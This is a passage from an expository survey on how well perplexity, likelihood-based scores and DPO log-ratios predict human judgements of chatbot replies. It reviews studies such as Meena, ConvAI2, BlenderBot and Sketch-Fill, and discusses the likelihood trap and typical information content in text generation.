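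Mehri and Eskenazi think this pattern comes from Reddit, the source of DialoGPT's training data. Comments there vary a lot in how interesting they are, which affects the replies they get, while most are understandable and nobody remarks on it. Reverse perplexity had the opposite strengths, identifying relevant replies well and popular ones poorly. Models from the same family can therefore give quite different information depending on which probability researchers compute.

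De Bruyn, Lotfi and colleagues (2022) refined the idea in *Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood*. Their score, FULL, uses only five complaints, among them "Not really relevant here" and "You're really boring". A reply scores well if all five are unlikely to follow it. Of the reactions they tried, negative ones were more informative than positive ones, with an average correlation with human ratings of 0.39 compared with 0.24. People rarely compliment a remark on its relevance, but a disappointed person may well say that it was irrelevant.

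*GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) scores a text by its probability after a prompt that describes the task and defines the quality to be judged, such as whether the text is engaging. The score is the sum of the log-probabilities of the text's tokens given this prompt. This assumes that the prompt makes text with the described quality more probable.

The table shows rank correlations on the conversations that Mehri and Eskenazi collected.

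| Score and model | Human rating | Single replies | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FED, best DialoGPT version | Overall impression | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| FED, as tested by Yeh and colleagues | Overall impression | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| FULL, BlenderBot (400 million parameters) | Overall impression | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| GPTScore, text-davinci-001 | Average over separate qualities | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| GPTScore, text-davinci-003 | Average over separate qualities | 0.33 | 0.14 |

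FULL's figures are probably too high, because De Bruyn and colleagues chose both the model and the five complaints by their correlation with these same ratings. That choice doesn't explain all of FULL's correlation, since the average negative reaction already had a correlation of 0.39. In the same comparison, the Reddit-trained DialogRPT had negative correlations at both levels.

The two GPTScore models are the same size, but text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, was the worse evaluator, especially of whole conversations. This fits the earlier finding that an assistant's probabilities partly reflect its own style. Training a model to write replies that people like does not necessarily make its probabilities more useful for identifying such replies.

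These correlations are not directly comparable with the Reddit results. Each Reddit pair contains two replies to the same context, while this test pools replies from different conversations and from three kinds of speaker. Crowdworkers rated Mitsuku's conversations 3.10 out of 5 on average, Meena's 4.11 and those between people 4.60. A score that only reflected whether a reply was in Mitsuku's style would therefore correlate fairly well with the ratings, even if it could not separate two good replies to the same message.

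Some later feedback models combine a question with training on human choices. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a type that receives a reply and the question of whether it is good, and uses the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. This score is still a likelihood, but of a verdict on the reply rather than of the reply itself.

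### The log-ratio in direct preference optimisation

Another approach compares a reply's probability before and after training on feedback. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chatbot on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without first building a separate reward model. It relies on the formula for the best distribution given above, solved for the score:

s(c, r) = β log[ π*(r | c) / π_ref(r | c) ] + β log Z(c)

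Z(c) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It depends only on the context, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reply's score from another's. This leaves the log-ratios, which measure how far training has raised or lowered each reply's probability. DPO adjusts the chatbot until the log-ratios predict the choices people made.

Suppose training halves the probability of a bland reply from 0.01 to 0.005 and quadruples the probability of a specific reply from 0.0001 to 0.0004. The bland reply is still 12.5 times as probable, so raw likelihood ranks it first. But with β = 0.1, the bland reply's log-ratio score is −0.07 and the specific reply's is 0.14. The difference between these scores predicts that people will prefer the specific reply 55 per cent of the time.

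Maximum mutual information corrects likelihood in a similar way. It subtracts the log-probability a reply has regardless of context, while DPO subtracts the log-probability the reply had before training on feedback. Both subtractions remove the advantage that common replies have.

But the preference information in the log-ratio comes from people's choices. Before DPO training, the chatbot and the reference model are identical, so the ratio of their probabilities is 1 for every reply. DPO therefore supports a narrower claim than FED does. It shows that a model's probabilities can store preferences, but not whether learning to predict text puts any there.

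The derivation also assumes that training can set the probability of each reply independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that the equivalence between scores and policies holds for "tabular" models, which meet this assumption. In a real network, all replies share the same parameters, so raising the probability of one also changes the probabilities of others.

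### Whether preference training corrects the ranking

If training on preferences made preferred replies more probable than rejected ones, raw likelihood would become a good ranking after all. Chen and colleagues worked out how far perfect training would go. If a share q of raters prefers reply w to reply l, then

π*(w)/π*(l) = π_ref(w)/π_ref(l) × (q/(1 − q))^(1/β)

With q = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the last factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Training can therefore reverse the order only if the rejected reply started out less than 58 times as probable as the preferred one. A perplexity difference of just 5 per cent between two 100-token replies exceeds that limit, because it makes one reply about 130 times as probable as the other.

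Real training falls far short of even this limit. Using average log-probability and a middle value of β, Chen and colleagues calculated that the four preference-trained assistants they tested could rank 73 to 98 per cent of pairs correctly. The assistants actually ranked 53 or 54 per cent correctly.

To see what happens during training, the researchers applied DPO to three models, including Llama 2 7B, using Anthropic's preference data. In one run, when Pythia 2.8B performed best on held-out data, it had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs it initially ranked in the wrong order.

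A model can reduce its DPO loss without reordering the replies, because any increase in the preferred reply's probability relative to the rejected reply's lowers the loss. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. If the rejected reply is e⁵ (about 150) times as probable under the reference model, the order reverses once the loss falls to 0.47, again with β = 0.1. If it is e⁵⁰ times as probable, the loss must fall to 0.007. For 100-token replies, a gap that large means the preferred reply's perplexity is only 1.65 times the rejected reply's.

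This is strong evidence against ranking replies by raw likelihood, even after preference training, but it is little evidence against using the log-ratio. Chen and colleagues also distinguish the two measures. They consider the ranking by raw likelihood more important in practice because chatbots generate text from their probabilities, not from ratios.

Their own results complicate that argument. Early in training, the accuracy of the raw order rose with the win rate. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's new replies to a baseline's. Later, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Ranking a fixed set of replies correctly and writing good new ones are separate abilities, and training can improve one while making the other worse.

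Later theoretical work largely confirms the dependence on the reference model. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) shows that, at the optimum of its training method, the log-ratio ranks replies in the order people prefer. Raw likelihood also does if the reference model already ranks them that way, or if β is small enough to let the trained model move far from the reference model.

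Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a harsher conclusion in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, which compares DPO with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a chatbot learns from a separate reward model's scores. They argue that if the reference model favours the rejected reply strongly enough, the two methods optimise different objectives, and DPO's loss can fall while the rejected reply remains more probable than the preferred one.

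Under Chen and colleagues' formula, however, perfect DPO and perfect RLHF produce the same distribution even then, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF can also leave the rejected reply more likely than the preferred one. The dispute is therefore partly about whether this outcome is a failure or a reasonable compromise with the reference model.

Yang and colleagues regard it as a failure, and add a term to the training objective to make the model rank the preferred reply first. On Llama 3 8B, this raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of chatbot replies to real user queries, from 28.9 per cent with DPO to 32.6 per cent. On AlpacaEval 2, a similar test, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 25.1 to 26.6 per cent. These tests score newly written replies, so they don't measure how well likelihood ranks existing ones.

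### How well the log-ratio generalises

A log-ratio can accurately distinguish good replies from bad ones even when the model cannot write a good reply. Razin and colleagues showed this by training a model on pairs of correct and incorrect routes through a graph, where a correct route visits every point once and returns to the start. The model's log-ratio identified the correct route in 99.3 per cent of new pairs, compared with 98.0 per cent for an ordinary reward model, but the model did not produce a single correct route itself.

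The log-ratio was much less reliable when the wording changed. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained models to favour replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed. The log-ratio and the ordinary reward models both ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases of those replies, the reward models were still perfect, but the log-ratio was right only about 2 per cent of the time, far below chance.

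Their explanation is that DPO-style training changes the probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of the other words that could fill the same position, and a paraphrase is made up largely of those other words. An ordinary reward model scores a reply from the network's internal representation of the whole text, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings.

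The experiment is an extreme case because it used only four replies of each kind. With six models trained on a large collection of general chat, the log-ratio was also less accurate than ordinary reward models on new replies, paraphrases and translations. But it did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code, so it seems to have more trouble with changes in wording than with unfamiliar topics.

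*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, tests a DPO-trained assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B. The assistant's log-ratio picked the preferred reply in 55.4 per cent of pairs, compared with 64.7 per cent for an ordinary reward model built on the same base. The two models were trained on different data, so the scoring method may account for only part of the gap.

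## Whether models or single replies are being compared

The Meena study found a correlation of about 0.97 between perplexity and human judgement, while Gao and colleagues found a correlation of about zero. Both results can be right, because the Meena study compared whole models and Gao and colleagues compared single replies. The studies also differed in the texts used to compute perplexity and the qualities people were asked about.

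### Averaging over many replies

Suppose that several chatbots each write many replies, and that every reply gets a computed score and a human rating. In both numbers, 2 per cent of the variance comes from which chatbot wrote the reply, and chatbots with higher average scores also have higher average ratings. Everything else that affects the two numbers is unrelated. If both variances are scaled to 1, then

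score = a + e and rating = a + f

where a is the chatbot's quality, with a variance of 0.02, and e and f are independent noise, each with a variance of 0.98. The two numbers share only a, so their correlation over single replies is 0.02.

Averaging over n replies by the same chatbot leaves a unchanged but divides the variance of the noise by n. The correlation between the averages is therefore

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98/n)

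| Replies averaged per chatbot | Correlation | R² | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Such a score would be very useful for choosing between chatbots and useless for choosing between two replies.

Differences between chatbots could realistically account for 2 per cent of the variance in single judgements. This would happen if judges called 60 per cent of replies sensible on average and the chatbots' own percentages had a standard deviation of 7 points. Developers would consider 7 points a big difference.

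Averages can even hide a trend in the opposite direction. Suppose that within each chatbot's output, higher-scoring replies get slightly lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.1. The correlation across all single replies is then −0.08, but the chatbots' averages over 1,000 replies still correlate at 0.95.

The tests by Gao and colleagues could not show differences between models, because people wrote all the comments in the Reddit pairs and the machine-written pairs apparently all came from DialoGPT. Their results are therefore not evidence against a link between perplexity and quality when whole models are compared.

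### Human text and generated replies

The example uses the same score at both levels, but the two studies computed perplexity on different text. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* reports held-out perplexity, which Google's researchers computed on conversations between people, not on the replies that the judges rated. Gao and colleagues computed perplexity on the replies that people had rewarded. Averaging those scores for each model would not produce the Meena study's measure.

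The two kinds of perplexity can give opposite results. The best version of Meena had the lowest held-out perplexity of all the versions, but the replies it gave the highest probability were poor. When the researchers asked it "Why do you like the ocean?" and searched for the most probable replies, the top ten were three versions of "Why don't you like the ocean?" and seven of "I don't like the ocean, I love it." All ten scored higher than any of the ten replies the researchers drew at random, which mentioned snorkelling, huge waves and the smell of the sea.

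Similarly, Gao and colleagues tested their three feedback models on pairs of one human reply and one reply by the chatbot DialoGPT. The models were trained only on votes and comments on human replies, yet they scored the human reply higher in 64 to 67 per cent of pairs. DialoGPT generated its replies with a method that allows only the most probable words at each step, so it would probably assign them lower perplexity than the human replies. Averaging reply perplexity for each speaker would then rank DialoGPT above people.

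### Sketch-Fill-A-R

Averaging can explain why the two studies disagree, but it doesn't show that held-out perplexity predicts which models people prefer. The Meena versions all had the same training data and decoding method, so a harder test would compare models that work in different ways.

*Sketch-Fill-A-R* (Shum, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) built such models for PersonaChat, a set of conversations in which two crowdworkers play characters described in a few sentences and get to know each other. The system writes a sketch of a reply with empty slots, such as "that is great! I am a ___ ___", then fills the slots with words from its character's description. Variants with an A in their name can also attend to particular parts of the description and the conversation. Variants with an R fill the slots in many ways, score each result with a separate language model, and keep the reply with the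 lowest perplexity.

For each of 100 conversations, the researchers asked five people to choose between a reply from one of their variants and a reply from an existing model, KVMemNet.

| Model | Held-out perplexity | Votes for it | Votes for KVMemNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| KVMemNet | 34.54 | – | – |
| Sketch-Fill | 26.75 | 120 | 380 |
| Sketch-Fill-A | 24.17 | 103 | 396 |
| Sketch-Fill-R | 26.74 | 275 | 225 |
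| Sketch-Fill-A-R | 24.99 | 266 | 232 |

The model with the lowest perplexity lost by the widest margin. Sketch-Fill and Sketch-Fill-R had nearly the same perplexity, but Sketch-Fill lost badly and Sketch-Fill-R won narrowly. The difference came from how they chose words to fill the slots. A bad choice produces "I am a twenty double" instead of "I am a stunt double". On a five-point scale, raters gave Sketch-Fill 2.98 for fluency and Sketch-Fill-R 4.45.

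The perplexity comparison with KVMemNet favours Sketch-Fill. Shum and colleagues measured their own models' perplexity on sketches, in which a single slot marker stands for each rare word from the character's description, and the marker is easier to predict than the word. The markers make up 8 per cent of the words, so Sketch-Fill's advantage would disappear if predicting each hidden word were as hard as choosing among about 24 equally likely words. The comparison between Sketch-Fill and Sketch-Fill-R doesn't have this problem and is the stronger evidence.

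Perplexity also helped Sketch-Fill-R win, because the system used perplexity from the separate language model to reject badly filled sketches. This fits the earlier evidence that a very high perplexity can indicate a garbled reply. Perplexity was therefore useful for choosing among candidates but misleading for ranking the models that wrote them, which is the opposite of what the averaging example would suggest.

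For single replies by Sketch-Fill-A-R, the researchers report Pearson correlations with perplexity of −0.01 for fluency, −0.20 for consistency and −0.15 for engagingness. The negative signs mean that more probable replies got slightly better ratings. With 100 replies, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.1, so the result for engagingness could easily be due to chance. The correlation with fluency may be so close to zero because the perplexities came from the part of the system that writes sketches, while grammatical mistakes tend to arise when the slots are filled. Another possible reason is that the language model had already removed the worst candidates.

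In longer conversations, the model with lower perplexity also got higher engagement ratings. People who talked to the models for 20 turns rated Sketch-Fill-A-R 2.41 out of 5 for engagement and KVMemNet 1.93. But there were only 30 conversations with each model, and the ratings varied widely.

### The ConvAI2 competition

*The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition between a larger set of independently built chatbots at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2018. Twenty-three teams entered chatbots for a task based on PersonaChat. The organisers first ranked the entries by three automatic measures: held-out perplexity, the ability to pick the real reply from 20 candidates (Hits@1), and word overlap with the real reply. They invited the top seven to the next round, and six accepted. About 100 crowdworkers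 then chatted with each finalist for four to six turns and rated their enjoyment of the conversation from 1 to 4.

| Finalist | Perplexity | Hits@1 (per cent) | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | – | 17.1 | 3.11 |
| Hugging Face | 16.28 | 80.7 | 2.68 |
| Little Baby | – | 64.8 | 2.44 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 29.94 | 13.8 | 2.33 |
| Happy Minions | 29.01 | – | 1.92 |
| ADAPT Centre | 31.4 | – | 1.60 |

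Hugging Face had won all three automatic rankings, yet Lost in Conversation was clearly more enjoyable. These results don't show whether perplexity failed to identify the best chatbot, because the organisers list no perplexity for Lost in Conversation to compare with Hugging Face's. Hits@1 clearly did fail, since the winner, Lost in Conversation, picked the real reply only 17.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for Hugging Face.

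Among the four finalists with both perplexity and enjoyment scores, lower perplexity and higher enjoyment have a rank correlation of 0.8. This is weak support for perplexity, because a random ordering of four items would produce a correlation at least that high one time in six. Dinan and colleagues considered the data insufficient for measuring such correlations in depth. They thought that automatic measures can distinguish a trained model from an untrained one, but doubted that these measures can distinguish models of similar quality.

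The automatic ranking also determined which chatbots people judged. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) points out that this procedure can eliminate the system people would have liked best. Word overlap was a particularly bad filter. The organisers found that a program that answered every message with "i am you to do and your is like" would have scored higher on word overlap than every entry.

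To understand why Hugging Face lost, the organisers reread a sample of conversations without knowing which chatbot was which, and again preferred Lost in Conversation. A common complaint was that Hugging Face's chatbot asked too many questions. In 100 conversations, it began a reply with a word like "what" or "how" 107 times, compared with 12 times for people. Each question may have been a probable reply to the message before it. Held-out perplexity can't measure this problem because it is computed on human conversations, which don't contain the chatbot's earlier questions.

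### Decoding at fixed perplexity

Changing how a model decodes its replies can change people's judgements of it while its held-out perplexity stays the same. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) tested a 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, which they developed at Facebook. The model generated replies with beam search, which keeps several partial replies at each step and extends the most probable ones. This tends to produce short replies, so the researchers prevented the model from ending a reply before it reached a minimum length.

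They had each version of the model talk to itself, showed people two of these conversations, and asked which speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long conversation. Each comparison used about 140 judgements.

| Minimum length (tokens) | Preferred the version with a minimum (per cent) | Preferred the version without (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52 | 48 |
| 10 | 68 | 32 |
| 20 | 83 | 17 |
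| 40 | 82 | 18 |

All five versions have the same weights, so they have the same held-out perplexity. In conversations with people, requiring replies of at least 20 tokens raised the average reply length from 9.5 to 21.3 tokens.

The minimum reply length also changed how BlenderBot compared with Meena. Judges who compared published Meena conversations with BlenderBot's were split 50 to 50 when BlenderBot had no minimum, and preferred BlenderBot by 75 to 25 when it had one. Judges asked which speaker sounded more human chose Meena by 54 to 46 without the minimum and BlenderBot by 65 to 35 with it. Google's researchers had likewise raised Meena's SSA from 72 to 79 per cent without retraining it.

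A larger version of BlenderBot, with 9.4 billion parameters, had a lower perplexity than the smaller model on the conversations used for the last phase of training (8.59 against 8.98), but it beat Meena by only 67 to 33 on engagingness. When judges compared the two BlenderBot models directly, 56 per cent preferred the smaller one. Both that margin and the gap in perplexity are narrow, so the result doesn't establish that larger models are less engaging. Roller and colleagues concluded only that the relation between perplexity and engagingness is not straightforward.

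A larger drop in perplexity coincided with a clear improvement. Before the last phase of training, the 2.7-billion-parameter model had an average perplexity of 13.71 on the conversations used in that phase and beat Meena by just 53 to 47. Training on them reduced its perplexity to 8.98 and increased its lead to 75 to 25. But crowdworkers had produced these conversations to show personality, knowledge and empathy. The model may have become more engaging because it learned from engaging conversations, and the drop in perplexity may only reflect that it had learned them. Training on dull conversations might have lowered its perplexity on them without making it more engaging.

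### Noise that perplexity hardly detects

The decoding method used after training can change the quality of a model's text without changing its perplexity. But even a model that samples directly from its own probabilities can have a good perplexity and produce terrible text. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows this with a short argument about image models that also applies to dialogue.

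Take a good model p and a useless one q that produces only noise. Build a third model that uses p for 1 per cent of its replies and q for the other 99 per cent. It gives a human reply r the probability 0.01p(r) + 0.99q(r). This is at least 0.01p(r), so

log[0.01p(r) + 0.99q(r)] ≥ log p(r) − log 100

and log 100 is about 4.61. The combined model's log-probability for any reply is therefore at most 4.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) below the good model's. Over a reply of 30 tokens, that is 0.154 per token. If the good model has a perplexity of 10, the combined model's is at most 10 × exp(0.154), or about 11.7. For replies of 100 tokens, it is at most 10.5.

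The loss is so small because, when the combined model scores a human reply, the first few words make it almost certain that the reply is not noise. It then predicts the remaining words about as well as the good model does. When it writes a reply, it has no earlier words to go on, so it starts with noise 99 times out of 100.

The reverse can also happen. Theis and colleagues describe a model that stores its training examples and reproduces them almost exactly. Its output looks excellent, but it gives new examples a very low probability. In dialogue, such a model would only repeat replies that people had written, so it could be pleasant to talk to despite a very high held-out perplexity.

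No developer would deliberately build the noise model, and the argument doesn't show how often ordinary training produces something like it. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good replies, but it could still correlate strongly with them. Theis and colleagues discuss an earlier study that found such a correlation for small patches of images, and warn that it might vanish with models trained for other objectives, or even with a different set of models. The same warning applies to Meena, whose versions were so similar that there were few explanations other than perplexity for the differences between them.

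### Engagingness and humanness

SSA measures whether replies are sensible and specific, so even a perfect correlation between it and held-out perplexity would not show that people enjoy the replies. In *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019), more than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each of 28 configurations of a chatbot for six turns, then rated several qualities of the conversation. These included how much they had enjoyed it (engagingness) and whether they thought the other speaker was a bot or a human (humanness), both on a scale from 1 to 4.

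Many configurations used one trained network with a perplexity of 26.83, which would have ranked fourth in ConvAI2's automatic evaluation. With ordinary beam search, the network scored 2.35 for engagingness. Penalising repetition during decoding raised this to 2.89, and a stricter set of rules against repetition raised it to 3.01. When the researchers instead very strongly favoured words related to the user's last message, the network produced near-nonsense and scored 2.10.

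The most engaging configuration, which the researchers had trained further to control how often it asked questions, scored 3.07 for engagingness, close to the 3.31 of human partners. It scored 2.42 for humanness, compared with 3.40 for people. See and colleagues conclude that a chatbot need not be human-like to be enjoyable. This configuration asked a question in about 66 per cent of its replies, compared with 29 per cent for people. That casts some doubt on the explanation that Hugging Face lost the ConvAI2 prize because its chatbot asked too many questions.

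Two qualities can have very different average scores and still rank chatbots similarly. The correlation between engagingness and humanness, calculated from the published averages for the 28 configurations, is 0.94. Much of this comes from eight plainly defective configurations that scored badly on both. Among the other 20, the correlation is 0.53. That figure is uncertain because the engagingness averages of these 20 differ by little more than their standard errors, which are about 0.09.

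So whether people judge humanness or engagingness matters less when a comparison includes broken chatbots, since nobody enjoys talking to them or mistakes them for people. It matters more when all the chatbots are competent. The larger BlenderBot model did about as well as the smaller one on humanness, beating Meena by 66 to 34, but fell behind the smaller one on engagingness. A measure that tracks human-likeness, as perplexity did for Meena, could therefore help developers reject bad chatbots but still be a poor guide to which of the good ones people would rather talk to.

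### A study that could settle the question

No study described here compares both models and single replies while keeping everything else the same. Meena's versions covered a range of perplexities, but nobody rated how engaging they were. People did rate the engagingness of See and colleagues' chatbots, but those all came from one network and its further-trained copies, so they are of little use for testing perplexity. Gao and colleagues had engagement data for single replies but no models to compare.

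A better study would have many chatbots from different developers reply to the same messages. People would judge every reply by one measure of engagement, such as whether they want to continue the conversation. Researchers would then use these judgements to calculate both correlations, one across replies to the same message and the other across the chatbots' averages. They would need each chatbot's held-out perplexity on a shared set of human conversations, measured per character because the chatbots split text into different tokens. They would also need the perplexity of each reply under a single outside model, which can be averaged by chatbot and so tested at both levels.

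Each chatbot would also have to use several decoding methods. If held-out perplexity predicted engagement only when all chatbots used the same method, it would measure how good a model could be, and developers would still have to test the finished chatbot on people.

If reply perplexity had almost no correlation with engagement among replies to the same message, but its average for each chatbot ranked the chatbots well, averaging would explain much of the conflict. If only held-out perplexity ranked them well, the better explanation would be the choice of text used to measure perplexity. If neither did, the Meena result probably doesn't extend to engagement. Asking the same judges whether each reply was sensible and specific would then show whether the result holds for those qualities in a more varied set of models.

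The number of chatbots matters more than the number of replies. With 30 chatbots, a measured correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.7. With 100 chatbots, the range would narrow to about 0.3 to 0.6. If 40 chatbots each replied to 500 messages and three judges rated every reply, the study would require 60,000 judgements, about as many as Google's researchers needed to run their static test on eight versions of Meena.

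## Why probable replies and rewarded replies differ

Perplexity and feedback are only weakly related among single replies. Averaging over many replies can strengthen the relation, but it doesn't explain why it is so weak to begin with. Some possible reasons apply to comments that people wrote, such as the Reddit pairs, while others apply only to the text a model produces when it searches for highly probable replies.

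### How often people say something

Forward perplexity reflects how often people write a reply, not how others react to it. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two forums answer the message "I ran my first marathon today". In each forum, 300 people write "Congratulations!" and one asks "Do you still have all your toenails?"

| Reply | Share of writers | Average votes, forum A | Average votes, forum B |
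|---|---|---|---|
| "Congratulations!" | 0.3 | 2 | 30 |
| "Do you still have all your toenails?" | 0.001 | 30 | 2 |

A model trained on the text of either forum learns the same probabilities, so it ranks the two replies in the same order. That order matches the order by votes in forum B and is the opposite of the order by votes in forum A. A better model wouldn't help, because even a perfect one would only reproduce how often each reply occurs, and those frequencies are compatible with any pattern of votes.

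The example proves that how common a reply is need not match how well it is received, but the two could still be related in practice. People who want upvotes may copy remarks that have worked before, which would make popular replies common. But *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) suggests that people avoid stating the obvious, an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice. Readers may also tire of a reply they have seen many times. The near-chance accuracy on Reddit could mean that these tendencies cancel out or that all of them are weak.

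### Names, links and spelling

Perplexity also varies between human replies for reasons that have little to do with their value. Suppose a ten-token reply has a perplexity of 10. If the writer replaces a word with a probability of 0.1 with a surname with a probability of 0.00001, and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 25. A misspelling can have the same effect. Adding a link of eight tokens, each with a probability of 0.001, would raise the original reply's perplexity from 10 to 77. Replies on specialised topics also have higher perplexity because they use rarer words.

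Differences in incidental wording, such as names and links, weaken any correlation between perplexity and feedback. If these differences are unrelated to feedback, they multiply the correlation by the square root of the share of variance in log-perplexity that they don't explain. A correlation of 0.3 would fall to 0.21 if they explained half of the variance, and to 0.09 if they explained 90 per cent. They would have to explain 99.9 per cent to reduce it to 0.01, about the size of the correlations on Reddit. Incidental wording could therefore obscure a modest correlation, but it is unlikely to fully account for the Reddit results. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the variance it explains.

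### What reverse perplexity measures

Reverse perplexity is low when the reply makes the message easy to guess. Suppose someone writes "My cat has learned to open the fridge." A reader who saw only the reply "Your cat can open the fridge?" could reconstruct the message almost word for word, while a reader who saw only "Time to start charging him rent" could guess just that somebody is living at the writer's expense. The near-copy therefore has much lower reverse perplexity, though the joke may well get more votes.

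Reverse perplexity therefore measures relevance, mainly the kind visible in the wording. This fits two findings. Reverse perplexity successfully distinguishes real replies from random ones, and DialoGPT tended to copy the user's message when its developers trained it to maximise p(c | r).

Combining the two directions doesn't always solve the problem. Meena's most probable reply about the ocean, "Why don't you like the ocean?", nearly repeats the question, so its reverse perplexity would probably be low too. "It's pretty and soothing", one of the random replies, is a better answer, but it could describe many other things.

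Relevance may also stop helping once readers can take it for granted. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) measures how much the preceding text raises the probability of a story's next sentence. By Bayes' rule, as in the derivation of maximum mutual information, the same number also measures how much the sentence helps to predict the preceding text. Its average rank correlation with writing quality was −0.11, so sentences more closely tied to the story so far did slightly worse. On Reddit, replies that made the message easier to guess did slightly better, perhaps because Reddit comments are often off topic and professional fiction seldom is. Both correlations are small, however, and Sui's quality scores came from a model trained on expert writers' preferences.

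### The likelihood trap

A different problem arises when a decoding method searches for text to which the model assigns high probability. Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to continue the openings of 5,000 web documents with various decoding methods. They computed the perplexity of each continuation under the same model and counted how many ended in a repetitive loop.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Ending in a loop (per cent) |
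|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28 |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94 |
| Most probable token at every step | 1.50 | 73.66 |
| Random sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22 |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36 |

Nucleus sampling draws each token at random from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 95 per cent. The text it produced had a perplexity close to that of human text, while beam search produced text far more probable than what people normally write. Beam search can fall into loops because each repetition of a phrase makes another more probable. Holtzman and colleagues found this effect for the vast majority of phrases they tested. They conjecture that larger models trained the same way won't solve the problem, since predicting one word at a time favours obvious wording.

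In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured how human ratings of text change with its likelihood. They gave a version of GPT-2 the first 20 words of a text and had it write 30 more tokens. They chose 100 continuations covering a wide range of likelihoods and had crowdworkers from a pool of 146 rate them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

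Ratings rose with log-probability up to −58.09 and then fell, a pattern the researchers call the likelihood trap. With natural logarithms, the turning point corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. Their examples include three continuations of a sentence about a company's phone menu:

| Continuation | Log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the opening sentence | −23 | 2.2 |
| Reasonable | −86 | 18 |
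| Nonsense | −229 | 2,100 |

Fewer than 0.5 per cent of the model's random samples were more probable than the turning point. This may explain why Meena gave better replies when it picked the most probable of 20 candidates than when it picked from 400. If 0.5 per cent of a chatbot's random replies are more probable than the turning point, it will pick one of them about 10 per cent of the time from a set of 20, and 87 per cent of the time from a set of 400. These figures are only illustrative, because the 0.5 per cent comes from a different model that wrote news-like text.

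A direct search can find much more probable replies than picking from 400 candidates. For Meena's replies about the ocean, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* reports length-adjusted log-likelihoods between −3.31 and −1.70 with beam search, compared with −12.98 for the most probable of the random replies.

Likelihood can be a poor guide to quality even when a decoding method avoids the trap. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues built a method that favoured probable continuations but discarded any beyond the turning point, and raters liked its output less than that of the usual methods. One reason may be that a single cut-off does not suit every opening, as it removed nearly half of the samples for some. In another test, raters compared equally likely continuations and clearly preferred those drawn with a bias towards probable words at each step. Equally probable texts can therefore differ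 noticeably in quality.

The trap doesn't explain the Reddit result well. If most human comments are less probable than the turning point, as GPT-2's random samples were, then they fall in the range where ratings rise with likelihood, and forward perplexity should have predicted votes better than chance. Very short comments such as "lol" may be more probable than the turning point, but there would have to be many of them to cancel out the trend among the rest.

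### Typical information content

In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) offer a more general explanation. The information content of a text is its negative log-probability, so the more predictable a text is, the less information it carries. They propose that people find text natural when its information content is close to the average for the language, boring when it is much lower, and hard to process when it is much higher.

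*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses a biased coin to show why the most probable text is unusual. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But so many sequences have 60 heads that exactly 60 heads comes up about 8 per cent of the time, while 100 heads practically never does. Similarly, a conversation made entirely of the most probable replies would be unlike any that people have.

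To test the idea, Meister, Wiher and colleagues generated stories and news summaries using several decoding methods. Five people rated each text, judging stories on fluency and naturalness and summaries on quality and accuracy. Texts whose information content was within one standard deviation of the model's average got significantly higher ratings than the rest. But fewer than 5 per cent of all the texts were more surprising than this range, so the study mainly confirms that people rate overly probable text lower, and provides little evidence about overly surprising text.

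Enforcing typical information content also made little difference to readers' ratings. Locally typical sampling restricts each step to words whose information content is close to the average under the model's predictions at that point. With a large version of GPT-2, its stories received average ratings of 4.13 and 4.15 at two settings, compared with 4.09 to 4.13 for other methods and 4.12 for human stories, with standard errors of 0.02. Text may need typical information content to sound natural, but natural text is not always engaging, and the study did not ask raters which story they would rather keep reading.

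### Testing for an inverted U

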